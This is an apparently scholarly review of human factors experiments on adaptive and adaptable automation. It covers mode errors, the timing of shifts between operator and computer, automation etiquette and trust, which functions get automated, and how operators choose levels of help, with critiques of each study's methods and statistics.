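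Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits, used the term "automation surprise" for moments when a machine does something its operator did not expect. A surprise is different from a mode error. The officers of the Royal Majesty were in error the whole time they relied on the display, but they were surprised only at the end. An early surprise can be useful because the operator learns that her understanding of the system is wrong while she can still act.

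Pilots are especially likely to miss changes they did not command, such as those triggered by a sensor reading or a built-in rule. In a purely adaptive system, every shift is of this kind. Cockpit automation also relies heavily on visual displays that a pilot has to look at directly, so a pilot looking elsewhere may get no sign of a change.

### Counting the errors

Few experiments have counted mode errors. Montgomery (2001) counted them in two experiments with students, reported in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*. In the first, 17 students kept two reservoirs within safe limits, reset any of four gauges that rose too high, and clicked on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over the gauges.

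In one scheme, the students made every shift themselves by pressing a key. In the others, the computer took over the gauges when a student's performance declined, and either the student decided when to take them back or the computer returned them once her performance recovered. A tone and a label on the screen announced each shift the computer made. Montgomery counted a mode error whenever a student responded to a gauge that the computer was already handling.

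Each student completed 30 monitoring periods, all shorter than 10 minutes. The screen changed in discrete updates, so the table gives errors per 100 updates while the gauges were automated. The last column is the product of the two averages and is only approximate.

| Who made the shifts | Updates with gauges automated, per monitoring period | Mode errors per 100 such updates | Mode errors per monitoring period |
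|---|---|---|---|
| Student in both directions | 18.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Computer to automation, student back | 52.9 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Computer in both directions | 30.1 | 9.4 | 2.8 |

The error rate was highest when the computer made the shifts in both directions, even though it announced every one. But those students spent much less time with the gauges automated than students who decided when to take them back, so the two groups made about the same total number of errors. Students who made every shift themselves had a far lower error rate and far fewer total errors than either group.

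Montgomery suggests that students became confused because the computer informed them of shifts without involving them. Some of the errors may simply be late key presses. A student who is already reaching for a gauge key when the computer takes over will press it too late, even if she notices the shift at once. The more often the computer takes over, the more often this will happen.

Students lost no points for a needless key press. The count did not include the more dangerous mistake of ignoring a gauge that has come back to manual control. Students caught fewer of the high gauges when the computer made the shifts in both directions (87%) than when it only took over (92.5%), but this is weak evidence of neglect because in the first case they also handled the gauges themselves for more of the time.

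### Which scheme performed best

According to Montgomery's summary, system performance was best when the computer took over the gauges after performance slipped on any of the three tasks, and the student decided when to take them back. Students using this scheme caught 95% of the high gauges, compared with 86% for students who made every shift themselves, and they reacted faster to the red bar. Control of the reservoirs, the main task, did not differ significantly between any of the schemes.

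Yet the same scheme earned the fewest points, averaging 1,367, while students who made every shift themselves earned the most, averaging 1,714. Much of this difference came from the scoring, which gave students 20 points for each gauge they reset but nothing for those the computer reset. When Montgomery credited the automated resets too, the two schemes were almost level, at 1,869 and 1,872 points. The computer's shifts therefore helped only with the secondary tasks, and this benefit depended on leaving the gauges to the computer for long periods.

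### Signals in place of imposed shifts

In the second experiment, with 18 students, the computer signalled when to shift control instead of making the shifts in both directions itself. A tone meant that the student should press the key to hand over the gauges or take them back. If she ignored it and the reason for it persisted, the label changed colour with later tones, from white through blue, green and yellow to red. This is an advice design, like the coloured switches in the Army experiment.

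With the signals, the rate of mode errors no longer differed significantly from the rate when the computer took over and the student chose when to return. Montgomery infers that the signals may have removed the extra errors seen with two-way shifts. That is plausible, since a student who presses the key knows that something has changed. But none of the students in the second experiment worked with imposed two-way shifts, so the inference relies on comparing two experiments with somewhat different tasks. With only 18 students, a real difference could also easily have gone undetected.

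The signals also reduced reliance on automation. With them, students left the gauges to the computer for 39 updates per monitoring period, compared with 63 when the computer took over by itself. As a result, they caught 89.5% of high gauges instead of 95%. Students who made every shift without signals still had the lowest rate of mode errors, at 1.1 per 100 updates, though the difference was significant only when the reservoirs were hard to control.

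### What people notice, and what it costs them

Even several cues at once may not keep people from misreading the mode. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, had 40 people, all but one of them military, work on a later version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for 20 minutes. The tracking task changed between manual and automatic after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Six people had misread the mode in Rowan's previous experiment, so the training now covered the shifts. Participants also had a reference sheet, and six visible or audible cues showed which mode was on.

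Fifteen of the 40 people still did not immediately notice that the tracking had become automatic. Rowan suggests that the cues were too weak to draw their attention away from the tracking.

Shifts may take effort even when people notice them. Participants' pupils, which widen with mental effort, were larger after a shift than before it. The difference was significant when Rowan compared the 30 seconds on either side of the shift, but not when he compared a full minute. He concludes that even a shift meant to reduce workload can add to it for up to 30 seconds.

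The other measures support this conclusion less than Rowan suggests. Participants rated their workload about once a minute. In the 30 seconds around a shift, the ratings averaged 39% with automatic tracking and 50% with manual tracking, almost the same as over the whole session (37% and 51%). Performance did not change significantly around the shifts either. Pupils also widen when something startles a person, so the widening may have been a sign of alertness more than of effort.

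Still, if adjusting to a shift takes around 30 seconds, very short spells of automation make little sense. In the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, when a participant started automatic tracking, it ended after 10 seconds. Participants would have had to adjust to getting the joystick back before they had adjusted to being without it.

### Different levels for linked tasks

An operator can also lose track of the settings when related tasks have different levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun describe a series of experiments on this with the Air Force drone simulation. Each time new imaging jobs came in, participants assigned the jobs to drones and then rerouted the drones. Each task could have a low level of automation, with many manual selections, or a high one.

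In one experiment, people finished both tasks faster when the tasks had similar levels of automation than when one level was high and the other low. The participants reported little workload, so the researchers ran a harder version. Similar levels again led to better performance on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun take this as evidence of mode errors.

However, their evidence is slower or poorer performance, not a count of wrong actions. Switching between two ways of working could slow someone down even if she always knew which setting was active. It is also unclear what makes two levels equal when the tasks differ. For example, a list of suggested routes may need much more checking than a list of suggested drones.

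Either explanation is a problem for adaptive automation. The usual way to relieve an overloaded operator is to automate one task and leave her the rest, as the software in the Army experiment did, but this tends to produce mixed levels of automation. The benefit on the automated task then has to outweigh any confusion or slowing on the other tasks. An experiment that scores only the automated task will miss these effects.

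### Shifts that operators expect but are not ready for

One remedy for surprise is to plan the shifts in advance and show the plan to the operator. Small, Lee and Mann (2018), in *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, built such a system and tested it with 20 people. The job was to drive a remote robot around a course and close four valves with its arm. The plan divided the work on each valve into driving to the right sector, finding the valve and closing it, and set how much the computer would do at each step.

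In the mixed version, participants chose points on the route and the robot drove to them. Participants then steered the robot into position while the software highlighted the valve in the camera image. As soon as the system judged that step complete, the computer took over and closed the valve.

Operators knew this shift would come, but it often came too early. The software counted the step as complete when it detected the valve, even if the operator wasn't yet happy with the robot's position. It then locked her out, and she had to watch the arm struggle from a poor starting point. Some operators found this so frustrating that they tried to hide the valve from the robot's camera until they were ready.

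Small and colleagues observed this during the trials but did not measure it. Average workload in the mixed version was no higher than when people did all the steps themselves with the same progress tracking (37.7 versus 40.2), so the frustration did not show in the total. But the hidden valve is good evidence that the trigger was wrong, because the operators were deliberately giving the system false information to delay a shift they couldn't refuse.

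The operators already knew what was happening but needed to control the timing, so an announcement would not have solved this problem. Small and colleagues propose that the operator should report when she is satisfied with the robot's position, and that the system should make her report one of the conditions for the shift. The plan would still determine what happens next.

### Switching back and forth

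A system that responds to performance or workload can also undo its own shifts. When the operator is overloaded, the computer takes over a task. Her workload then falls below the limit, so the computer hands the task back, and she is overloaded again. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, call this a "yo-yo effect" that can itself raise workload.

Their own system has two safeguards against it. The software estimates the operator's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It automates the tasks she isn't currently working on only after three estimates in a row show overload. The software also predicts how well she will perform over the next minute, from 0 to 1. It automates those tasks if the prediction falls below 0.70 and hands tasks back if the prediction rises above 0.85. Because of the gap between these limits, a prediction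 that varies between 0.72 and 0.80 causes no shifts.

The three-in-a-row rule could prevent many false alarms. The software makes 720 estimates an hour. If each had a 10% chance of showing overload when there was none, acting on single estimates would cause about 72 false alarms an hour. Three false readings in a row would occur less than once an hour if the errors were independent. But they are not, because each estimate uses the previous 30 seconds of data and so shares 25 seconds with the one before. One burst of noise can therefore spoil several estimates in succession.

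Waiting for three estimates also delays help by 10 seconds when the overload is real. Too much damping produces automation that hardly responds, which may have been the problem with the performance-based trigger in the experiment by Sauer and his colleagues. Heard and colleagues report better overall performance with their system, but they had only 18 participants and no version without the safeguards, so the result provides little evidence about the damping itself.

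Montgomery's second experiment compared a quick trigger with a damped one. Under the quick rule, the computer acted or gave its signal as soon as performance crossed a limit. Under the damped rule, performance had to stay beyond the limit and continue to decline for two updates. The damped rule produced about 200 more points per monitoring period and reduced the time in automation from 57 updates to 45. About half of the extra points reflect the scoring, since students earned nothing for gauges that the computer reset. The damped rule had no clear overall effect on mode errors.

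In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared partial and complete shifts of control, triggered by either heart rate or performance. Partial shifts triggered by heart rate led to more than twice as many errors as the other combinations. A second experiment tracked the level of automation over time and found no strong evidence that it settled within 30 minutes. Many experiments on adaptive automation use shorter sessions, so they may be measuring people and software that are still adjusting to each other.

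Another solution is to let the system start the help but not end it by itself. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) describes this approach in the Communications Scheduler, a wearable assistant for soldiers. When brain and heart signals indicated high workload, the Scheduler diverted unimportant radio messages to a handheld screen as text. It went back to normal only when workload had fallen and the user had caught up on the text messages and pressed a button to confirm this. Otherwise, she might have heard a message whose meaning depended on an earlier one she hadn't read.

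This prevents rapid cycling because the system cannot switch back until the user is ready. But people may leave the automation on. In Montgomery's first experiment, students who decided when to take back the gauges left them to the computer for 53 updates per monitoring period, compared with 30 when the computer returned them.

### When and how to announce a shift

Adaptive systems usually shift control because the operator is busy, which is also when the operator is least able to take in an announcement. The Communications Scheduler experiment shows what can happen to messages at such times. Eight men without military experience each played a platoon leader while walking a route outdoors. They kept counts of the soldiers and civilians reported to them by radio, ordered squads forward when all were in position, and answered maths problems on the handheld screen. Each did this with and without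 the Scheduler, at low and high task loads.

At the high load, when almost nine messages a minute arrived, the Scheduler significantly improved the accuracy of the counts and of the orders to the squads. Participants also answered the maths alerts in 3.8 seconds on average instead of 8.6, though this difference was not significant. But they knew less about the wider situation. With the Scheduler, they never got round to reading the text of the low-priority messages and answered none of the questions about them correctly, compared with 30% without it.

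Dorneich and colleagues report this loss as significant (p = 0.04), but they had usable scores for only five people, and an exact version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.06 with a sample that small. Even so, a fall to zero is hard to dismiss. It suggests that busy operators may never read a notice that they can leave for later.

An adaptive system should therefore treat the announcement of a shift as urgent, even when it holds back other messages. A label that changes without an alert is easy to miss, and a permanent display, like the extra panel in the Army experiment, only helps an operator who has time to look at it. But a system that shifts often would then interrupt the operator just as often, and people learn to ignore frequent alarms. Many pilots stopped using early versions of the airliner collision-warning system because they thought it raised too many false alarms. Damping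 the shifts so that they happen less often therefore also makes operators less likely to ignore the announcements.

A system can announce a shift through whichever sense is less busy. The one that Heard and colleagues built presents information visually if the operator's eyes aren't overloaded, and uses sound if she isn't speaking and the surroundings are quiet enough. If those channels are busy, it waits five seconds and then shows a visual message. That delay may not matter for an alarm about a gauge, but if a shift has already happened, the operator can act on the wrong setting before she is told.

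Sounds can also carry different amounts of information. *Auditory Cueing Effects on Human Performance with an Adaptive System* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people operated a remote robot to dispose of underwater mines. The experiment compared icons, spoken cues and earcons (short abstract sounds with a learned meaning) as ways of announcing changes in the task and in who controlled the robot. The cues varied in detail. Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar (2006) studied the same design problem in *Investigation of multi-modal interface features for adaptive automation of a human-robot system*. A detailed cue can explain the shift, but it takes longer to understand, and a spoken one may compete with radio messages.

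The timing of the announcement matters as much as its form. Montgomery's tone sounded with the shift, so a student learned of it only once the setting had changed. A warning a few seconds earlier would let her finish what she was doing and give her time to object, and a designer could then let her veto the shift with little extra effort. To give this warning, the system must predict that it will need to shift, which is easy with a planned schedule and much harder in a sudden emergency.

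### Whether good manners can win undeserved trust

Researchers use "etiquette" for the conventions that make a machine's behaviour seem appropriate to its users. In practice, etiquette is often about timing. One experiment tested this with 16 people, some of them pilots, on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. The participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while an automated adviser helped them diagnose engine faults.

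The polite adviser gave five seconds' warning before each message. It sent no message if the participant was already making the check it would have suggested, and it let her finish one check before proposing the next. The rude adviser interrupted without warning and urged her on before she had finished. Each adviser had a more reliable version, which gave correct advice on eight out of ten faults, and a less reliable version, which gave correct advice on six.

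People diagnosed more faults correctly when the adviser was more reliable, as expected, but also when it was polite. The polite, less reliable adviser led to almost as many correct diagnoses as the rude, more reliable one. Ratings of trust followed the same pattern, so politeness raised trust without making the advice more accurate.

It is less clear whether the extra trust was undeserved. An adviser that doesn't interrupt a diagnosis is more useful than one that does, so people had a practical reason to prefer it. If politeness had mainly led them to accept wrong advice, their diagnoses should have got worse with the less reliable adviser, but they got better. The extra trust did no visible harm in this task, though counting how often people followed wrong advice would test this more directly.

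The researchers also compared intrusive and unobtrusive general reminders, and found that intrusiveness did not significantly affect diagnosis or trust. They concluded that the harm came from rude and redundant instructions, not from interruption alone. But the comparison had only four participants, too few to rule out a considerable effect.

*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) describes a later experiment at Clemson University that varied etiquette, the importance of the task, the stage of automation and its reliability, again at 60% and 80%. A Clemson thesis with the same design reported that people trusted the automation with good etiquette, but performed better with bad etiquette in certain conditions. In those conditions, people's trust would be a poor guide to which system they should use.

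An operator may accept a well-timed, courteous proposal to shift control without asking whether the shift is a good idea. But blunt proposals would not necessarily give her a more accurate view of the system. In another experiment, people's trust in the automation declined even as its reliability rose from 50% to 100%. When reliability started at 70%, trust grew as the system improved. Courteous proposals might keep operators from giving up on an adaptive system while its designers correct a poor trigger, but they might also keep operators using a system whose trigger never improves.

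## Experiments that vary which function is handed over

How much a shift of control helps or disrupts an operator may depend on which function is handed over. She has little to catch up on when she takes back a routine key press, but if the computer has been deciding which aircraft is most urgent, she may have lost track of the traffic by the time its advice disappears. Some aids even add to her work, because she has to read and interpret what they show. The case for letting the system start a shift depends on the shift relieving her, which it may not do for some functions.

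### One air traffic task and four kinds of help

In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) automated a simplified air traffic control task one stage at a time. Forty students watched aircraft fly towards the centre of a radar screen and had to clear each one to land before it arrived or collided with another. Most of the screen was dark, so students had to move a small window across the screen to find the aircraft. One click on an aircraft opened a radio link, which took about 7 seconds. A second click issued the clearance, which took another 23 seconds.

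| Stage | What the computer did | What the student still did |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Moved the window around the screen and could lock on to an aircraft | Judged which aircraft were urgent and clicked twice |
| Analysing it | Listed all aircraft in random order, with speed, distance and possible collisions | Ranked the aircraft, found them and clicked twice |
| Choosing an action | Listed the aircraft in order of priority | Found them and clicked twice |
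| Carrying it out | Issued the clearance automatically after the first click | Found the aircraft, ranked them and clicked once |

Eight students received each kind of help, and another eight worked entirely by hand. All of them also had to keep a gauge within limits. The help came on when a student's score on the gauge task fell one standard deviation below her training average, and went off when it rose one standard deviation above that average. An experimenter switched the help on and off secretly and without warning.

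Students cleared the largest share of aircraft when the computer carried out the second step, although the four kinds of help differed only marginally (p < 0.1). In the second of two trials, this group also did better than the all-manual group during the minutes when the computer wasn't helping. While the automation was on, gauge scores were better when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it did analysis. Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better when adaptive automation takes over perceptual and physical functions than when it takes over analysis and decisions.

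Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. The simulation showed five aircraft at a time to the groups with help in gathering information or carrying out actions, and six to the other two, because preliminary tests suggested that this would even out the workload. But the score was the share of aircraft cleared, so a student who cleared the same number scored 20% higher with five aircraft than with six. The comparison with the all-manual group is also uneven, because the computer tended to take over when a student was struggling. The student's remaining manual minutes were therefore probably among the easier ones, while the all-manual group's average included the hard minutes too.

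Students did worse on the gauge with the table of analysed information than without it, apparently because the table held their attention. The system displayed the table when a student's gauge score was poor, on the assumption that the student needed help, and removed it only when the score rose. But the table itself lowered the score. An operator with an off switch could have removed the table, provided she realised that it was slowing her down. Rouse's argument for machine-initiated help therefore depends on the help reducing the operator's work.

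*Adaptive Automation of Human-Machine System Information-Processing Functions* (Kaber, Wright and colleagues, 2005) appears to report the same experiment, as does a 2002 paper by Clamann, Wright and Kaber. The three papers probably agree because they report a single finding.

### The same stage, different automation

In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005) used a fuller version of the task, with two airports and four runways. Eight people did the task by hand and with each kind of automation. Three times in each trial, the researchers blanked the screen and asked them about the three aircraft that mattered most at that moment.

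People perceived the situation best when the computer helped them gather information by briefly showing each aircraft's route and destination as a line swept around the radar. Comprehension was slightly better in manual periods than in automated ones, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.062). The statistics appear to treat 240 screen freezes as separate observations, although they came from only eight people, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest.

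The two experiments gave opposite results for help with carrying out actions. In the first, students with this help did best in their manual minutes. In the second, people with this help landed fewer aircraft in their manual periods than people with help in gathering or analysing information. Both aids were classed as help with carrying out actions, but they had little else in common. The first saved one click. The second handed every aircraft near the airports to an automatic tower that prevented conflicts, so an operator who lost it had to take charge of traffic she had not been managing.

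People had more conflicts between aircraft when the software helped with decisions than when they had the table of analysed information, even though the decision aid recommended how to resolve conflicts. Perry and colleagues suggest that people may have waited for the computer to warn them before they thought about a conflict.

In a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley, summarised by Perry and colleagues, participants had better situation awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. Johnson (2025) adds that intermediate levels and adaptive automation improved performance compared with fully manual or fully automatic control. In a 1997 study, Kaber switched the automation on and off on a fixed timetable and varied the length of the automated periods. Longer automated periods lowered rated workload. This may be because the machine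 did more of the work, so it doesn't show that people find longer periods easier to manage.

### Varying who and what together

*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* is the most direct test of whether the best initiator depends on the function. Forty people did an air traffic task with one of the four kinds of help or with none. They had one session with suggested shifts of control and another with imposed shifts.

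During automated periods, people did better when the computer had suggested the help than when it had imposed it. The researchers had expected imposed shifts to work better for analysis and decisions, but they found no evidence that the advantage of suggested help depended on which stage was automated. People also did better with help in gathering information than with help in making decisions.

If the groups were equal in size, only eight people had each kind of help, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate dependence on the stage. The advantage of suggestions is also hard to interpret, because it applies only to automated periods. A person who has to accept a suggestion can finish what she is doing first, while an imposed shift may come when she is halfway through a clearance. This is a real benefit of consent, but a fair comparison would also count the time people spent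 struggling without help because they had not yet accepted it.

### Matching the help to the overloaded sense

Two tasks at different stages can still compete for the same sense. In another experiment, 60 students steered a simulated ground robot while they watched for armed people in a video and for changes on a map, both visual tasks. For 31 students, a sound marked each change on the map. For the other 29, the computer took over the driving, which had not been very demanding.

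The students with the sound correctly identified 55% of the map changes, compared with 42% for those with automatic driving. Yet they reported more effort (74 versus 62 out of 100) and more time pressure (65 versus 51). The researchers suggest that the sound made students aware of changes they were missing, so they tried harder. If the sound had also freed visual attention, these students should have spotted more threats in the video, but the two groups did not differ significantly on that task.

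Each student had help that was always on in some sessions and help that changed with the difficulty of the map task in others. The researchers expected adaptive help to be useful only if it matched the overloaded sense. Heart-rate measurements seemed to confirm this. Adaptive help was associated with less strain for students who had the sound and more strain for those who had automatic driving. The workload questionnaire showed no such pattern.

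The timing of the help casts more doubt on this finding. The difficulty changed every six minutes, and the help followed each change three minutes later. In a 24-minute session, the help was therefore on for six of the twelve hard minutes and six of the twelve easy ones. A timetable that ignored difficulty could have matched the help to difficulty just as well. The "adaptive" sessions really tested half as much help, and students identified fewer map changes in them.

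### When adaptive and fixed help are almost the same

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) also compared adaptive help with a fixed alternative. Sixteen people supervised a drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. They identified targets in the drone's images, restarted or rerouted the robot, answered radio messages and pressed a key when a unit moved on the map. The aid took over target identification.

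In the fixed condition, the aid came on for everyone halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
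| Overall workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The differences between fixed and adaptive help were significant for map changes and workload, but not for the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute these differences to giving help only to people who need it, but nearly everyone needed it. The adaptive aid came on in every mission at the high task load, and at the low load it stayed off for only three people in the first round and one in the second. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, people therefore got the same aid at the same moment as in the fixed condition.

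The results were also the same when the researchers left out the people whose aid had stayed off. Tailoring cannot explain a difference between two groups of missions that received the same treatment. The difference might be due to chance, or to some other difference between the conditions that the description of the procedure doesn't mention. The experiment supports automating target identification much more strongly than it supports tailoring the aid, since both forms of the aid were far better than none.

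### Letting the operator choose which functions to delegate

None of these experiments let the operator decide which function to hand over. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, tested this at Idaho National Laboratory. Sixteen employees each ran a simulated chemical plant for about ten hours, including training, and had to keep seven quantities, such as tank levels and concentrations, within limits.

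All of them worked under four schemes. In the manual scheme they controlled every pump and valve. In the intermediate scheme the computer proposed a correction when a quantity drifted, and carried it out if they agreed. In the adaptable scheme they could delegate any of four sections of the plant, as long as they had also delegated the sections upstream. In the automatic scheme the computer ran everything, and they stepped in only if it failed.

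The table shows the average number of seconds that at least one quantity was out of range in the minute after a customer's order changed and in the minute after a pump fault.

| Scheme | After a change of order | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

More automation improved routine control but worsened performance during faults. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that adaptable automation would avoid this trade-off, but they conclude that it did not. In an earlier experiment with 101 students, they found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate schemes.

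Their own numbers can be read as slightly more favorable to the adaptable scheme. Compared with manual control, it showed 83% of full automation's improvement after a change of order, but only 56% of its deterioration after a fault. These ratios are rough, since individual averages after a fault ranged from 2 to 35 seconds. They also depend on how much people delegated, because someone who handed over the whole plant was in effect using the automatic scheme.

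If a faulty pump was under automatic control, the operator had to switch it to manual before she could correct it, which took extra time. The slower response to faults therefore need not mean that operators had lost track of the plant. The awareness questions can't show whether they had, because scores were almost perfect under every scheme. On the question about the current state of the plant, for example, the averages ranged only from 6.83 to 6.95 out of 7. The experiment shows what happens when operators choose what to delegate, but not whether a system would have chosen better, because it had no adaptive scheme.

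### Whether levels and stages predict performance

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, object that levels and stages of automation are too coarse to predict performance in realistic settings. When they tested professional operators in a plant simulator, they did not find the expected trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. Christopher Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because it lacked a measure of routine performance, assessed situation awareness poorly and may have included too few operators to detect the effect.

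The Idaho results do show the trade-off, but in a simplified plant run mostly by people who had never worked as process operators. Jamieson and Skraaning question the relevance of this kind of evidence. Le Blanc and colleagues themselves recommend repeating the work with nuclear operators in a full-scale control room.

The air traffic experiments partly support the objection, since the category "carrying out actions" covered both a saved click and an automatic control tower. But the stage of automation can still predict what happens when the automation is wrong. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and others in which people matched friendly units to enemy targets. One aid only listed the possible pairings with relevant facts, such as distances. The other aids ranked all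 the pairings, gave the best three, or recommended one.

When the advice was correct, the aids that ranked or recommended improved accuracy more than the plain list did. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three aids, but not with the list. The effect was stronger when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, presumably because people had less reason to check it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend that designers automate the gathering and analysis of information to a high level if necessary, but automate decisions only to a moderate level unless the software is perfectly reliable.

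This advice need not contradict the air traffic results, in which the table of analysed information was the least helpful aid for the gauge task. Rovira's experiment tested the effect of an aid being wrong, while the air traffic experiment tested the effect of an aid coming and going. A table of facts can be safer than a recommendation when the software makes mistakes, and still be a poor aid to switch on for a controller who already has too much to look at.

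## How operators use automation when the choice is theirs

An operator who can delegate part of her work has to decide what to delegate and when. She gets no benefit from the automation if she leaves it off during a busy spell, and she may not be ready when it fails if she has left it on too long. The case for adaptable automation depends on operators mostly avoiding both mistakes.

Practised operators can apparently choose well between manual and automatic control. In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) had people do a tracking task, manage resources and monitor several displays at once. When the computer did the tracking, participants monitored more slowly but more accurately, managed the resources better and reported less workload. In some periods they could switch the tracking between manual and automatic. Participants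 with seven hours of training did switch back and forth, and they performed better in those periods than when only manual or only automatic tracking was available.

Harris and colleagues conclude that operators should have discretion over automation. But their participants had seven hours of training, more than most of these experiments provide, and less experienced people may not switch as well. The result also doesn't show that operators time changes of control better than a system would, because the comparison was with tracking in which control never changed.

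Fatigue rose equally during manual and automatic tracking, even though people reported less workload when the computer did the tracking. An operator who hands over the tracking because she is tired may therefore have an easier job but get no rest. An adaptive system that responds to workload could make the same mistake by treating a fall in workload as recovery.

### Whether people use more help when the work gets harder

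Most experiments report how often people switched, but not when. The totals vary widely, from rare key presses in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues to frequent switches by people driving Chiou's simulated robot.

Such totals can't show whether an operator switched too late. In Melman's driving experiment, the researchers knew when each change of steering was due and found that some drivers switched early and a few late, but arrows prompted the drivers to switch. To measure lateness without prompts, an experimenter would have to raise the demand at a known moment and record how long the operator took to respond.

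Thropp and colleagues compared people's choices at two levels of demand. Thirty-six students had to pick out brief flashes of a line on a screen, brief tones in their headphones, or both. They could change the level of automation whenever they liked. At the lowest level, they worked alone. At the next, they answered first, then saw the machine's answer and could change their own. At the highest level they could choose, the machine answered and they had three seconds to veto it. Hardly anyone chose another option, which used one of these last two methods for the left side and the other for the right.

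Students spent 30% of their time at the highest level of automation when they had one task and 41% when they had two, a statistically significant difference. The session with two tasks always came last, so the increase may reflect good judgment about when to use automation, or students may just have relied on it more as they got used to it.

The students had scored either high or low on a scale of attentional control that 303 people completed. Low scorers spent 44% of their time at the highest level of automation and 14% working alone, compared with 29% and 30% for high scorers. The overall difference in how the two groups used the levels was not significant, though people may have been choosing help to suit their abilities. High scorers were not more accurate overall, and they reported more workload in the visual task (51 versus 42 out of 100).

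Many of these students probably picked one level and stayed close to it. If 41% of them had spent all their time at the highest level and the rest had never used it, the standard deviation would have been about 49 percentage points, the largest possible with an average of 41%. The actual figure was 43, so many students must have used the highest level nearly all the time or hardly at all.

### Help that would have been worth having

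Students would have done better in the visual task with more automation. Thropp and colleagues measured sensitivity, or *d′*, which is how well someone can tell targets from other stimuli:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of targets that a person recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other stimuli that she mistakes for targets. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. The machine was right about 90% of targets and 90% of other stimuli, so it scored 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56.

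When students did both tasks, they scored only 1.25 on the visual one, even with the machine's help. For someone who favours neither answer, that score means being right about 73% of the time. A student who chose the highest level of automation and never vetoed anything would have been right 90% of the time.

In another experiment, 32 different students had no choice of level. Half always answered before seeing the machine's answer, and half always used the level with a veto. Thropp and colleagues conclude that people performed better with a fixed level than with a choice, but they report no statistical test between the two experiments. The averages suggest that the amount of automation mattered more than the choice. Students who could choose scored about 1.65 across the visual and auditory tasks, compared with 1.77 for those who always answered first and 2.27 for those who always had the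 veto. Most of the apparent advantage of a fixed level therefore came from the students who had to use a high one. The comparison also slightly understates the scores of students with a choice, because their average includes answers they gave before seeing the machine's.

Students didn't make full use of the machine even when it gave them an answer. On the visual task alone, those who answered first were right about 60% of the time before they saw the machine's answer and 73% afterwards (scores of 0.50 and 1.20). Copying the machine every time would have made them right 90% of the time. The group with the veto also scored lower than the machine would have on its own, so their vetoes probably lowered their score overall. Copying would be a worse policy in a cockpit or a control room, where the operator often has information that the machine lacks.

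### Choosing how much explanation to see

An operator can also choose how much information the machine shows about its advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use advice more accurately when they make that choice themselves. The machine did the same job throughout, so the experiments separate the effects of choosing from those of having more or less automation.

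Students decided which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 150 missions. They weighed travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle, while allowing for conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 80% of the time. A brief explanation of the recommendation showed how much weight each factor had. A fuller one also showed which vehicle the program rated higher on each factor and how it calculated the scores. When the program had not accounted for rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so an attentive student could find the mistake.

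In one experiment, students chose between the brief and the fuller explanation before every mission in the adaptable part of the session. In the other, they saw the brief explanation unless they clicked for more.

| | Asked before every mission | Brief unless they clicked for more |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Share of missions with the fuller explanation | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
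| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Students who varied their choice | 57 | 55 |

Tatasciore and colleagues found that people who could ask for information did not use the advice more accurately than people who had no choice. They had expected those who asked for information to read it more carefully. When the choice came before every mission, students accepted correct advice 91% of the time, compared with 88% when they always had the brief explanation and 92% when they always had the fuller one. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, only more inclined to agree with the program than when they had the brief explanation. In the other experiment, accuracy also did not differ significantly between a choice and either fixed setting, except that people accepted correct advice slightly more often with a choice than with the brief explanation.

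Students did tend to ask for the fuller explanation on missions they found harder. In the experiment where they rated each mission's difficulty before choosing, the average rating was 5.5 out of 10 when they then asked for the fuller explanation and 3.9 when they didn't. But they did not ask for it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% versus 37%). An explanation that prevents a mistake is worth more when the mistake is more expensive, so this is a sign of imperfect judgement, unless the difference in the bonus was too small for students to care about.

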